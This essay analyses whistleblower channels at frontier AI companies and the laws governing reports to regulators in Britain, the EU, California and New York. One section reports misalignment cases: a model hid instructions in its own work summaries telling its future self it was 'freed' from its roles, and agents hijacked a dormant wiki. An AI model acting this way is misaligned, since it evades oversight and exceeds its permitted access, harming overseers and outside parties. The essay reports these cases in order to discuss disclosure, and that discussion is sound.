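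OpenAI doesn't regard its review of safety concerns as a formal investigation, and a company with similar rules might also argue that it therefore owes the reporter no monthly updates. This reading looks weak, because it would defeat the duty for the dangers the act is about. A sentence in the company's policy saying that the duty covers these reviews would remove the doubt.

The quarterly reports may be the most valuable part. Directors could learn from them about concerns that Compliance had decided not to escalate, if the reports describe individual cases rather than just count them. But a company that does only the minimum could leave its directors unaware of a grave concern for almost three months, long enough to release a model.

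The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because the protections might expose trade secrets. Anthropic nevertheless openly supported SB 53, according to Transformer. The trade-secret objection is weakest against internal channels, because information reported through them stays inside the company.

### Flagging a model instead of a colleague

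Since 16 September 2026, OpenAI's staff have had another process for cases where a model itself misbehaves. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The framework came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour.

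In one of the six cases, an unreleased model was writing summaries of its own work so that it could continue a long task. Researchers found 27 summaries into which it had inserted unrelated instructions, including a message that its future self was "freed" from the roles that bind other chatbots. An employee who comes across something like this can now start a formal process, which Outlook India's *You Are Freed* describes in wording close to OpenAI's own:

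1. Any employee may flag an example for the safety and alignment teams to investigate, and may ask them to consider it for public disclosure.
2. Technical staff establish what happened and what remains uncertain. They also check whether the behaviour affected anyone outside the company who needs private notice.
3. They assess whether OpenAI should disclose the case and which facts it can share.
4. The case follows one of three tracks, depending on how much investigation it needs.

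OpenAI aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. Many of these involve outsiders, and OpenAI's security and legal obligations then take precedence over the framework. OpenAI aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible, but may hold it back if, for example, a model has found an unknown vulnerability in widely used software.

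That exception is sensible, because publishing too early could help attackers. But it also leaves the incidents the public has most reason to hear about without a deadline. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would surely fall under the exception.

The framework followed a dispute over nondisclosure. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Under the new process, an employee who disagreed could have asked for disclosure and made the reviewers consider it, though the reviewers could still have refused on the same grounds.

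The right to ask is still useful, since the *Raising Concerns Policy* has nothing like it. Flagging a model is also socially easier than accusing a manager. It is slightly odd, though, that an employee who sees a model behave strangely usually gets a target date, while one who sees colleagues skip a safety test doesn't.

### Lawyers who receive complaints and defend the company

In December 2025, Transformer criticised OpenAI for running its whistleblowing channels through its legal team, which would also have to respond for the company if a complaint led to a dispute. AIWI had raised the same objection to the 2024 policy. The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, says company lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". It generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department.

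OpenAI's policy of January 2026 addresses part of this. Compliance now manages the Integrity Line, tracks each concern and coordinates the review, and OpenAI promises to handle reports independently and to check for conflicts before it assigns them. However, the statement that accompanied the policy still lists Legal among the four teams that handle reports of possible violations (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI hasn't explained how independent Compliance is from Legal and from the executives, as AIWI also noted.

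Involving lawyers can help the reporter. Lawyers know what retaliation the law forbids, and an executive may respond faster to a lawyer's warning about a lawsuit than to a safety researcher's warning about a risk. The company's interest and the reporter's often coincide, because both want a problem fixed early while the fix is cheap. Their interests diverge when the fix would delay a launch, or when a written finding could become evidence against the company.

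The conflict is clearest when the company dismisses the evaluator and she sues. Notes from the internal investigation could be her best evidence that the company took her concern seriously until the launch was at stake. But if the company's lawyers ran the investigation, the company holds the legal privilege and may use it to withhold the notes. AIWI points out that OpenAI hasn't ruled this out. The criticism is therefore still valid after the revision, though weaker.

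A company could meet most of it by having someone outside the legal department investigate safety reports and answer to independent directors. The company's lawyers could still advise, as long as any lawyer who handled a report didn't later defend the company against the person who made it.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In the month it published the new policy, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination* describes her as one of the company's top safety executives. She had objected to "adult mode", a planned feature that would let verified adults create erotica with ChatGPT.

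According to Thubron (2026), in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, the stated reason was instead a male colleague's accusation of sex discrimination, and OpenAI fired her after she had been on leave. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to her views on adult mode or any other issue she might have raised.

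Sources told the Journal that an advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked the company to reconsider the release. The council's request makes it more likely that her objection was serious, but neither the request nor the order of events shows why she lost her job. A company might use an unrelated complaint to remove a critic, or it might dismiss an executive because it takes discrimination seriously, even if it respects her views on a product.

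Such cases are hard under OpenAI's own policy, which counts discrimination as misconduct. If the colleague complained in good faith, the company owed him protection from retaliation too, and it couldn't drop his complaint just because the person he accused had opposed a launch. Both of them would have benefited from an investigator with no stake in adult mode, a written finding each could see, and an appeal to someone outside the management chain. The policy provides for a check on conflicts of interest but not an appeal, and the public doesn't know who investigated this complaint or what they found.

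OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn also left two differing accounts. A case against xAI may produce more evidence because it has gone to court. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that an engineer is suing the company, alleging that it fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety, bias and other risks of its chatbot Grok.

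### How risky it is to report inside first

AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. It also cites cases that the SEC documented, in which 95% of the retaliation victims had first reported internally.

Neither figure can be used to measure how much more dangerous internal reporting is, because most people report internally first. If 95% of all reporters started inside their company and everyone ran the same risk, 95% of the victims would be internal reporters. If only 75% started inside and 95% of the victims were still internal reporters, an internal report would be about six times as risky as an external one. If 97% started inside, as in the Australian surveys of public servants, internal reporting would be the safer choice. Some extra risk from reporting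 internally is still plausible, since an employer can't easily punish a report it doesn't know about.

Weak legal protection is a better reason for caution. AIWI warns that a company's promise not to retaliate usually creates no enforceable right beyond what statutes already provide, because most American technology workers' contracts let the employer dismiss them at will. The Supreme Court also held in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main federal law protecting people who report to the SEC, doesn't protect someone who has reported only internally. AIWI therefore recommends getting independent legal advice before any high-stakes internal report.

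### Whether staff know and trust the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies and found that a large share didn't know or understand their employer's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap that would make their working lives harder. One former insider said managers automatically learned when somebody had taken the training on internal reporting. If that is true, the employees most worried about retaliation would have good reason to skip it.

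AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or what percentage gave each answer, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is or which companies have it worst. The companies could easily find out with an anonymous survey of all staff, but none publishes one. Other industries are more open. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which AIWI cites, 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

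Anthropic has come closest among the AI companies to reaching AIWI's Level 2. It has committed to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, and had earlier informally shared some information about how much staff used its system. If it published such results regularly, it would be the first to reach Level 2.

A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms found that firms with more reports paid fewer and smaller government fines and faced fewer costly lawsuits. The most likely explanation is that employees report more where they trust the system, although well-run firms may have both more reports and less misconduct. The number of reports alone would therefore be easy to misread. An AI company could give more useful information by publishing how many reports led to a change, and how many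 of the people who made them still worked there a year later.

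## How a concern reaches a regulator

An employee at an AI company can write to a government agency at any time, but how much the letter achieves and how much it harms her depend on three conditions. The agency must have legal power over the matter, she must have enough evidence to meet the law's standard of belief, and a law must forbid her employer from punishing her for reporting to that agency. Governments have often provided these separately. For example, the European Commission opened a reporting website for AI workers more than eight months before the law protecting its users took effect.

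### Britain asks for more at each step

In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, and the concealment of any of these. The Act covers dangers even when no law is broken, which makes it more useful for AI safety concerns than section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code.

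In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a worker who reasonably but wrongly believed he was reporting a crime could still be protected.

A worker must show more to tell a regulator than to tell her employer. Suppose an evaluator in London runs a test once, and the result suggests that a new model gives detailed help with making a poison. She can tell her employer on that basis, because the result tends to show a danger. To tell a regulator, she must also reasonably believe that her information and any allegation in it are substantially true, so she would be wise to repeat the test first. The regulator must be a "prescribed person", meaning one on an official government list, and she must reasonably believe that the matter falls within its listed field.

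A worker who tells a journalist or a campaign group must meet much stricter conditions to be protected. She must again believe that the information is substantially true, and she must not act for personal gain. She must also have already told her employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably expect to be punished for doing so. If no prescribed person covers the matter, it is enough that she reasonably fears her employer would hide or destroy the evidence. The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances, including who received it and what the employer or regulator did about any earlier report. For an exceptionally serious failure, the Act does not require an earlier report or a fear of punishment or lost evidence, but the other tests still apply.

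The Act doesn't require her to take these steps in order. She may go to a prescribed regulator before telling her employer, provided she meets the higher standard.

The list of prescribed persons covers AI poorly. Britain has no general AI regulator, and each body on the list covers its own field, such as data protection or financial services. The Health and Safety Executive's entry includes dangers to the public from people's work, which might cover releasing a model, but that agency doesn't supervise AI developers. The government's AI Security Institute understands frontier models far better but has no regulatory powers. Unless ministers add it to the list, a worker who warns it must pass the same tests as one who calls a newspaper, although a tribunal would probably find the institute a more reasonable choice.

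### The European Union lets the worker choose

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive sets the same standard of belief for internal and external reports. A worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true when she reported it, and that it concerned a breach of EU law in a field the Directive covers. She can tell her employer, an authority, or both in either order. Governments must encourage her to report internally first, but only where her employer can deal with the breach effectively and she sees no risk of retaliation.

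The European Commission's 2018 proposal would generally have required people to report a concern internally first. The European Parliament pressed to let them choose between reporting internally and going directly to a regulator, and this became law.

An authority normally has seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. If it takes no appropriate action in that time, the worker may go public, whether or not she reported internally. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes the breach presents an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. She may also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because officials are colluding with the company.

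The Directive protects more people than British law does, including self-employed contractors, job applicants and shareholders. Once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, her employer must prove that it acted for another reason. But it covers fewer subjects. It protects reports of breaches, including acts that defeat the purpose of an EU rule, but not reports of dangers that no covered rule addresses. Member states can protect more reports. Ireland, where several American AI companies have European offices, also protects reports of danger to health or safety, and French law covers threats to the general interest.

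| Recipient | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Reasonable belief that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show wrongdoing or danger | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a covered breach |
| Authority | The same, plus a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true and within the prescribed person's field | The same as for the employer; no earlier internal report needed |
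| Press or public | The belief in substantial truth, no personal gain, reasonableness in all the circumstances and, unless the failure is exceptionally serious, an earlier report or an accepted reason for not making one | The same belief, plus no appropriate action by the authority, an imminent or manifest danger, or a risk of retaliation or failure at the authority |

The British design makes sense if a false allegation does more harm the further it spreads, and if a worker usually has more evidence by the time she considers going to a regulator. But an evaluator may be unable to repeat a test once her employer knows she is worried. The European rule is easier for a frightened person to follow because it has only one standard of belief, though she must find a breach.

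### The AI Office's tool

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. On 24 November 2025 it opened an online tool where people with a professional connection to a model's developer can report suspected breaches. They can write in any official EU language, remain anonymous and exchange messages with the office through a secure inbox.

The Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. An employee who used the tool earlier had the Directive's protection only if her report also concerned a field it already covered, such as product safety or data protection. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on the same date. Anyone who reported in the tool's first eight months therefore took a larger risk, and the office that received the report had less power to act on it.

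The Directive works through the national laws of member states, so an employee in San Francisco can use the tool but can't count on European law to stop a Californian employer from dismissing her. She may still have useful information for the office, because a model built in California and sold in Europe has to follow the AI Act.

### Whom SB 53 lets a worker tell

SB 53's protection for employees who report safety concerns took effect in January 2026. It covers only staff whose jobs involve critical safety risks, so an engineer who comes across a danger outside her own job may not be protected. A covered employee can report to California's attorney general or any federal authority. Inside the company, she can report to someone with authority over her, or to another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. In each case, she needs reasonable cause to believe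 that there is a violation of the act or a catastrophic danger.

An employee could easily report to the wrong office. Under the same act, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services runs a channel for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents, but the whistleblower provision doesn't name that office as a recipient. An employee who used its form instead of writing to the attorney general might have to rely on section 1102.5 and meet its requirement of a legal violation.

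The danger test depends on the cause of the harm as well as its size. The mass casualties or billion-dollar damage must be a foreseeable result of a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A model that helps a terrorist build ordinary bombs meets none of these conditions, no matter how many people the bombs might kill.

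If a covered employee sues over retaliation, she has to show that her report contributed to the employer's decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. That rule would matter in disputes like those over OpenAI's dismissals, where the two sides give different reasons for the same decision. From 2027 the attorney general must also publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports, which should soon provide some evidence of how much they use this route.

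### New York's portal

In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists the laws she could enforce. The state's SHIELD Act requires companies to keep personal data reasonably secure, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers hacking. From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents. She also has broad civil powers to address other violations of law.

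These laws give her clear authority over a stolen database or an agent that breaks into another company's systems. They give her much less authority over a model that is dangerous but legal to release, although her invitation mentions both unsafe and illegal conduct.

A different law, section 740 of New York's Labor Law, protects employees who report activity they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York because most states protect only reports of legal violations. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Illinois is another exception, because its statute protects any employee who believes in good faith that their employer's activity poses such a danger.

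Under Section 740, an employee who reports to a public body is normally protected only if she has first made a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and given the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor would conceal the problem or destroy evidence, or already knows about the problem and won't correct it. There are also exceptions for danger to a minor and for a risk of physical harm. A worker who doesn't know about this condition could lose her protection by accepting the attorney general's invitation too quickly.

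### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give workers the same protection in every state. Legal 500 reports that it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and that it was still pending on 5 November 2026. It would protect reports of security vulnerabilities that could let a foreign country or someone else steal AI technology. It would also protect reports of an "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law on AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger.

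Under the bill, a worker could report to appropriate government officials or inside the company. Bullock and Arnold point out that it wouldn't protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. Contracts couldn't waive the bill's protections, so a broad confidentiality agreement couldn't block a covered report. The bill offers no financial reward. It also creates no office to receive reports, so an employee would still have to find the right agency herself.

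The bill doesn't require an internal report first, but its wording gives some workers a reason to make one. A company can hardly fail to respond to a danger it doesn't know about, so an evaluator who is the only person who noticed a flaw might have a stronger claim after telling her manager. If the executives have already seen the results and approved the release, she can point to their decision instead.

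Sayidali and colleagues thought the proposal's best chance was the annual defence bill. In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Chris Coons proposed adding nearly identical protections to that bill. Any bill that the present Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether the FRONTIER Act would close the state routes

Another federal bill could weaken what the states already offer. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

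As introduced, the bill probably wouldn't end the states' protection for workers. Its clause on incident reports covers reporting "by a developer", which the bill defines as an entity that builds or owns a model, so it doesn't cover an employee's tip to an attorney general. The bill would also leave in place general laws that don't target AI developers, such as section 1102.5 and section 740. SB 53's ban on retaliation does target AI developers, but a duty not to punish an employee doesn't fit naturally into any of the three areas.

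The indirect effect could be larger. SB 53 protects a report that the developer has violated the act. If Congress overrode the act's duties on transparency and incident reporting, a developer would have far fewer ways to violate it, and most workers would have to meet the much harder danger test. New York's attorney general would probably lose her new powers under the RAISE Act too, but she could still keep the portal open and enforce the laws on data security and hacking.

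The FRONTIER Act gives workers little in return. It has no whistleblower protections, although an earlier draft from the same two representatives, the Great American AI Act, included them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Members of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore those from the public. Critical safety incidents include only events that have already happened, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control. The bill has a separate channel for warnings about catastrophic risk, but only large developers can use it.

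An employee who foresaw a catastrophic release would therefore have no formal way to warn the department. This omission is strange because the same bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the release by emergency order if the risk was imminent.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only less stringent state laws, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. She published a summary of the changes on 19 November, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

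This approach should leave state whistleblower protections in place, since any protection is stronger than none. SB 53's other duties would survive only if they were more protective than the federal ones, and it isn't clear who would decide that. States without their own laws would gain nothing. Utah's HB 286 would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

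### One release, different answers

The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that, once a user bypasses its safeguards, provides very effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. Suppose an evaluator finds this and thinks each attack could kill 20 or 30 people. The executives read her results and consider an attack unlikely. They describe the tests honestly, follow the company's published safety policy and plan to release the model in three weeks. No American law clearly forbids the release. The evaluator wants to know whether she can safely tell an authority and whether that authority could act.

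| Where she works | Is her report protected? | Could the authority stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Probably, if a prescribed person covers the danger; otherwise she must meet the stricter tests for wider disclosure | Probably not; no regulator supervises the release of AI models |
| European Union | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the company has breached its duty to mitigate systemic risks; some national laws also cover danger alone | Yes, if the AI Office finds a breach; it can restrict or withdraw a model |
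| California | Doubtful; she knows of no violation, and conventional explosives fall outside SB 53's danger test | Probably not |
| New York | Probably; she can argue that her supervisors already know and won't act | Probably not, though the attorney general could ask questions |
| Anywhere in the United States, if the AI Whistleblower Protection Act passes | Probably, as a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Not under that bill, which gives no agency new powers over releases |

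Although the release was lawful in America, it may breach the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including serious threats to public safety that can spread widely. It is debatable whether a few safeguards that users can get around are enough, but the evaluator only needs reasonable grounds to believe there is a breach.

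California's SB 53 would protect her report if the model helped people make a pathogen that could kill hundreds, assuming her job makes her a covered employee. The attorney general still couldn't stop the release just because it was dangerous. If the company had also misled the public about that risk, it would have violated SB 53, and the attorney general could seek a financial penalty.

The Institute for Law & AI explains that federal law gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. In New York, she might therefore be protected against dismissal but still face a trade-secret claim if she attaches the full test results to her report. It would be safer to take legal advice first, then describe the danger in general terms and let the attorney general ask the company for the documents.

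An evaluator may not be able to tell whether a release is lawful. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with file sharing. When Napster launched in 1999, nobody knew for certain whether its practices were legal. By the time courts had decided, new sites were using slightly different technology, and lower courts allowed them until the Supreme Court intervened in 2005. A law that protects only reports of violations requires an evaluator to predict such rulings, whereas a danger test relies on a judgment she is trained to make.

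### Whether the company should hear first

An evaluator has good reasons to tell the company before a regulator. Only people inside the company can postpone a release the same day, while a European authority can take three months just to give feedback. A colleague may also know of a safeguard that the evaluator hasn't seen, which would prevent a false alarm. Reporting internally also keeps the company's secrets inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI warns that an overly broad whistleblower law could let a company obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its employees.

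Most workers who raise concerns already do so inside the organisation first, so a law requiring this would change little for them. It would mainly remove protection from the few who go straight to an authority, so the case for it depends on why they do that.

Some people who go to the regulator before raising a concern internally are probably careless or hold a grudge. Others have a release date approaching, or a manager who they think will delete the logs. Anonymity is another strong reason to go to the regulator first. If an evaluator has already argued about explosives tests in a meeting, her employer can easily guess who made an anonymous complaint about the same tests. If the regulator hears first, her employer has fewer clues.

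New York's exceptions are meant to cover these cases, but she has to predict whether a court will agree that the danger was imminent or that her supervisor wouldn't have acted. If she is wrong, she loses her protection. The "reasonable opportunity" to correct the problem is also vague. If a court thought that two weeks was reasonable, the attorney general would hear about the explosives one week before the release. A worker who was already unsure about reporting might well give up.

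A compulsory internal report also achieves little when executives already know about the problem. OpenAI's executives, for example, knew about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack because two employees had warned them.

The need to protect trade secrets is a better argument for a secure government channel than for telling the company first. A confidential report to an official reaches a competitor only if the official leaks it or someone hacks the agency. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a formal channel could ease companies' fears, especially if it were the only route with legal protection. The FRONTIER Act has a sensible rule for its own channel, which limits access to staff with a specific need to know. A state attorney general could adopt the same rule without waiting for Congress.

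Direct access can even lead to more internal reporting, because a company that can't stop employees from contacting the attorney general has to give them a reason to come to it first. In response to New York's portal, the law firm's summary on Mondaq advises AI companies to audit their internal channels so that employees have a meaningful way to raise concerns before going outside the company.

For frontier AI, the European rule therefore seems better than New York's. It encourages internal reports but leaves the decision to the worker, who knows her manager and the release date. If regulators receive too many weak reports, Britain's higher standard for external reports is a reasonable alternative, because it requires better evidence without making the worker alert her employer. The case for compulsory internal reports would be stronger if authorities spent much of their time on problems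 that a team leader could have fixed in a day. The AI Office and New York's attorney general could help settle this by publishing how many of the concerns they received had already been raised with the company, and what happened after they were raised.

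## How a regulator can match its response to the report

Officials who receive a report have to decide how much to do about it. They could phone the company, demand documents, test the model or go to court. Frazier's second claim is that they can respond more lightly when the stakes are lower. But "stakes" could mean what the worker could lose by speaking up, the consequences for the company or the size of the possible harm, and the claim is much stronger for some of these than for others.

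### What "stakes" can mean

A consultation always requires less of a worker than a formal report does. This is a good reason for an adviser to take her call without demanding proof, but a regulator cannot use it to judge how serious the flaw is.

Even a casual first contact can have enormous consequences for the company. One question about an odd test result could end up postponing a major release. Because these consequences depend largely on what the regulator decides to do, officials would be reasoning in a circle if they justified a light response by saying it won't hurt the company much. They can reasonably consider how much a mistake would waste. A phone call about a false alarm wastes an hour, while a halted release may waste millions, so officials should usually start with quick, inexpensive checks when the evidence is thin.

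Frazier's claim is most convincing when it refers to the size of the possible harm. If a chatbot sometimes invents a refund policy, a letter to the company is enough, and little harm results if the letter fails. But when a report arrives, officials seldom know how large the harm could be.

A lighter response can mean less punishment, such as forgiving an honest mistake, or less checking, such as taking the company's word. Forgiving a mistake is fairly safe as long as someone verifies the fix, but a regulator can safely take the company's word only if little damage would result if the company were wrong.

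### The enforcement pyramid

The standard theory of how to match a response to a company's behaviour comes from *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by Ian Ayres, who later co-wrote the proposal for information escrows, and the criminologist John Braithwaite. The book presents a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, because regulators should use it most often. Warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties come next, and suspending or revoking the company's licence is at the top. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company won't cooperate, and moves back down when it does.

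A regulator starts with persuasion because it takes few resources and because many companies will fix a problem once someone points it out. Punishing a company that was willing to cooperate can make it resentful and secretive. A regulator that has tried persuasion also looks fairer when it imposes a penalty.

Persuasion works because the regulator can impose a severe penalty if it fails. Suppose a regulator asks a company to delay a release by two weeks to repair a safeguard, and the delay would cost $50 million. If the largest possible fine is $1 million, a company that cares only about money will refuse, even if the fine is certain. If the fine could reach 3% of a turnover of $20 billion, or $600 million, a one-in-ten chance of paying it has an expected cost of $60 million, so the company does better to agree. The regulator gets the delay with a phone call, without imposing the fine. These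 numbers are invented, and real companies also care about their reputation and staff, but a regulator that can't penalize a refusal depends entirely on goodwill.

A regulator also needs the sanctions in the middle of the pyramid. If its only sanction is to ban a model, the company knows it won't do so over a late document.

Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid assumes that the regulator and the company will deal with each other repeatedly, and that a failed attempt at persuasion won't do too much harm. These assumptions are reasonable for most workplace hazards and pilots' errors, and American agencies have used versions of the pyramid in both areas for years. Braithwaite later described starting with dialogue as a presumption that a compelling enough reason can override.

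### A letter or an inspection

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, answers some complaints by sending an officer to inspect the site and others with an inquiry, which involves no visit. Under its *Field Operations Manual*, OSHA conducts an inquiry by contacting the employer by phone, email or letter, describing the alleged hazard and asking for an answer, normally within five working days. It encourages the employer to send measurements, photographs or other evidence.

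A report normally leads to an inspection if it meets any of nine criteria. The most important for comparison with AI are:

- A current employee or a representative signs a written complaint, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that a violation exposes employees to physical harm or that death or serious injury is imminent.
- The information alleges an imminent danger or a violation that could cause serious harm, whether or not anyone has signed it.
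- The employer's answer to an inquiry is inadequate, or the person who complained shows that it is false.
- The employer has a record from the past five years of egregious, wilful, repeated or uncorrected violations.

A worker's phone complaint is non-formal until she signs it, which she normally has five working days to do. If she doesn't and the hazard seems minor, OSHA sends its letter. If the alleged hazard is serious, the missing signature doesn't matter. This is probably the closest existing match to Frazier's idea, because an informal contact can lead to a lighter response unless the allegation is grave. In a summary of its complaint policy, OSHA similarly explains that the gravity and likelihood of a hazard trigger an inspection, and that labeling a report a "complaint" or "referral" doesn't by itself determine whether OSHA inspects.

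When OSHA sends an employer a letter of inquiry, it tells the worker how the employer answered. She can dispute the answer in a signed letter, which makes her complaint formal. An employer who ignores OSHA's letter can expect an inspection.

OSHA's practice falls short of its rules, according to auditors for the Labor Department's inspector general. The trade magazine Safety+Health reported that the auditors sampled 76 complaints and found that OSHA had spoken to the complainant in only 38. In 11 of 30 cases that met the criteria for an inspection, the file contained no clear reason why OSHA didn't inspect. OSHA disputes many of the findings. The sample is small, and a missing explanation doesn't prove a bad decision, but it suggests that inspectors sometimes choose the lighter response without having to justify it.

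An AI regulator could copy the two levels but not the five days, because a release might come sooner than that. A letter could also expose the worker. OSHA withholds a complainant's name and other identifying details on request, but a lab asked about one skipped test may still know which of three evaluators complained. Asking for the records of every test on that model would hide her better, but it would also mean more work for the company.

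### Forgiving the pilot and fixing the fault

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has gone further in replacing punishment with correction. Since 2015, its inspectors have dealt with many unintentional errors through "compliance actions", such as counselling, extra training or on-the-spot correction. The FAA's *Compliance Program* explains that a compliance action doesn't count as a finding of violation, and that people generally qualify if they are competent and are willing and able to cooperate. The errors must come from something like a flawed procedure, a simple mistake, a misunderstanding or a skill that has faded.

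Intentional, reckless and criminal conduct doesn't qualify for leniency. Under the FAA's order *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Program* (June 2022), legal enforcement is also appropriate if someone refuses or fails to fix the problem, or if an error, even an accidental one, creates an unacceptable risk. Repeated errors may lead to enforcement too.

The Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Safety* (2020) shows how much the policy changed inspectors' work. Administrative actions, such as warning letters, fell from more than 6,000 in fiscal year 2012 to fewer than 2,000 in 2019. At Flight Standards, the office that does most of the FAA's oversight, administrative and legal actions together fell by 82%, from 4,998 to 881. Legal enforcement across the agency fell only slightly. The median civil penalty stayed at roughly $5,000 to $6,000, and the median suspension of a certificate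 rose from 60 days to 90. So the FAA mostly removed the milder forms of formal enforcement and kept the more severe ones.

It is much less clear whether flying became safer as a result. Officials in five of the seven field offices that GAO interviewed thought compliance had improved, as did eight of 13 industry associations and organisations, but the officials run the programme and it spares the industry from penalties. The FAA also pointed to a fall in fatal accidents but admitted that other causes contributed. It had expected to close cases faster but did not. In 2020 it had no plan to evaluate the programme across the agency, and officials in one office thought an evaluation unnecessary because they already understood the benefits.

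The FAA has since set up a council to oversee the programme and completed annual internal assessments, and GAO closed its recommendation after seeing the evidence in May 2025. One goal in those assessments is that people correct the errors inspectors find. That is worth measuring, but it can't show whether a warning letter would have worked as well or whether leniency prevented any accidents.

Airlines that report their own violations get similar treatment. The FAA's guidance on voluntary disclosure, *AC 121-37B* (2023), describes a policy of forgoing civil penalties when an operator detects a violation, promptly discloses it and acts to stop it happening again. An AI authority could offer companies the same terms for incident reports, though it would need a way to check that they had disclosed everything.

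### Why NASA receives the reports

Pilots may still hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that can suspend them. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, by the aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised this when it created a confidential reporting system in 1976, so it asked NASA to run it. NASA's analysts look for hazards in the reports and remove details that could identify who sent them. The system receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. NASA has issued over 8,150 safety alerts from these reports, about one for every 280.

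Reporting also gives the pilot limited immunity. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions, which Rotor & Wing International quotes from the agency's circular. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years, and she must have reported within 10 days. NASA forwards reports of accidents or crimes to the relevant agency with the reporter's name attached.

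This combines leniency about punishment with serious attention to the hazard. It fits only some AI cases, because the immunity protects someone who reports her own mistake, while most whistleblowers report somebody else's. Suppose an engineer breaks a model's misuse monitoring with a bad software update and nobody notices. She is probably the person best able to explain the failure, but she has good reason to keep quiet. A promise of immunity if she reports it within 10 days could reveal the outage weeks earlier.

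An immunity rule is harder to write for AI than for aviation. Aviation regulations are detailed, so an inspector can usually tell whether a pilot broke one. But people may disagree about whether a frontier developer's decision to release a model with weak safeguards was reasonable, mistaken or reckless.

### Nearly 25,000 tips and 47 awards

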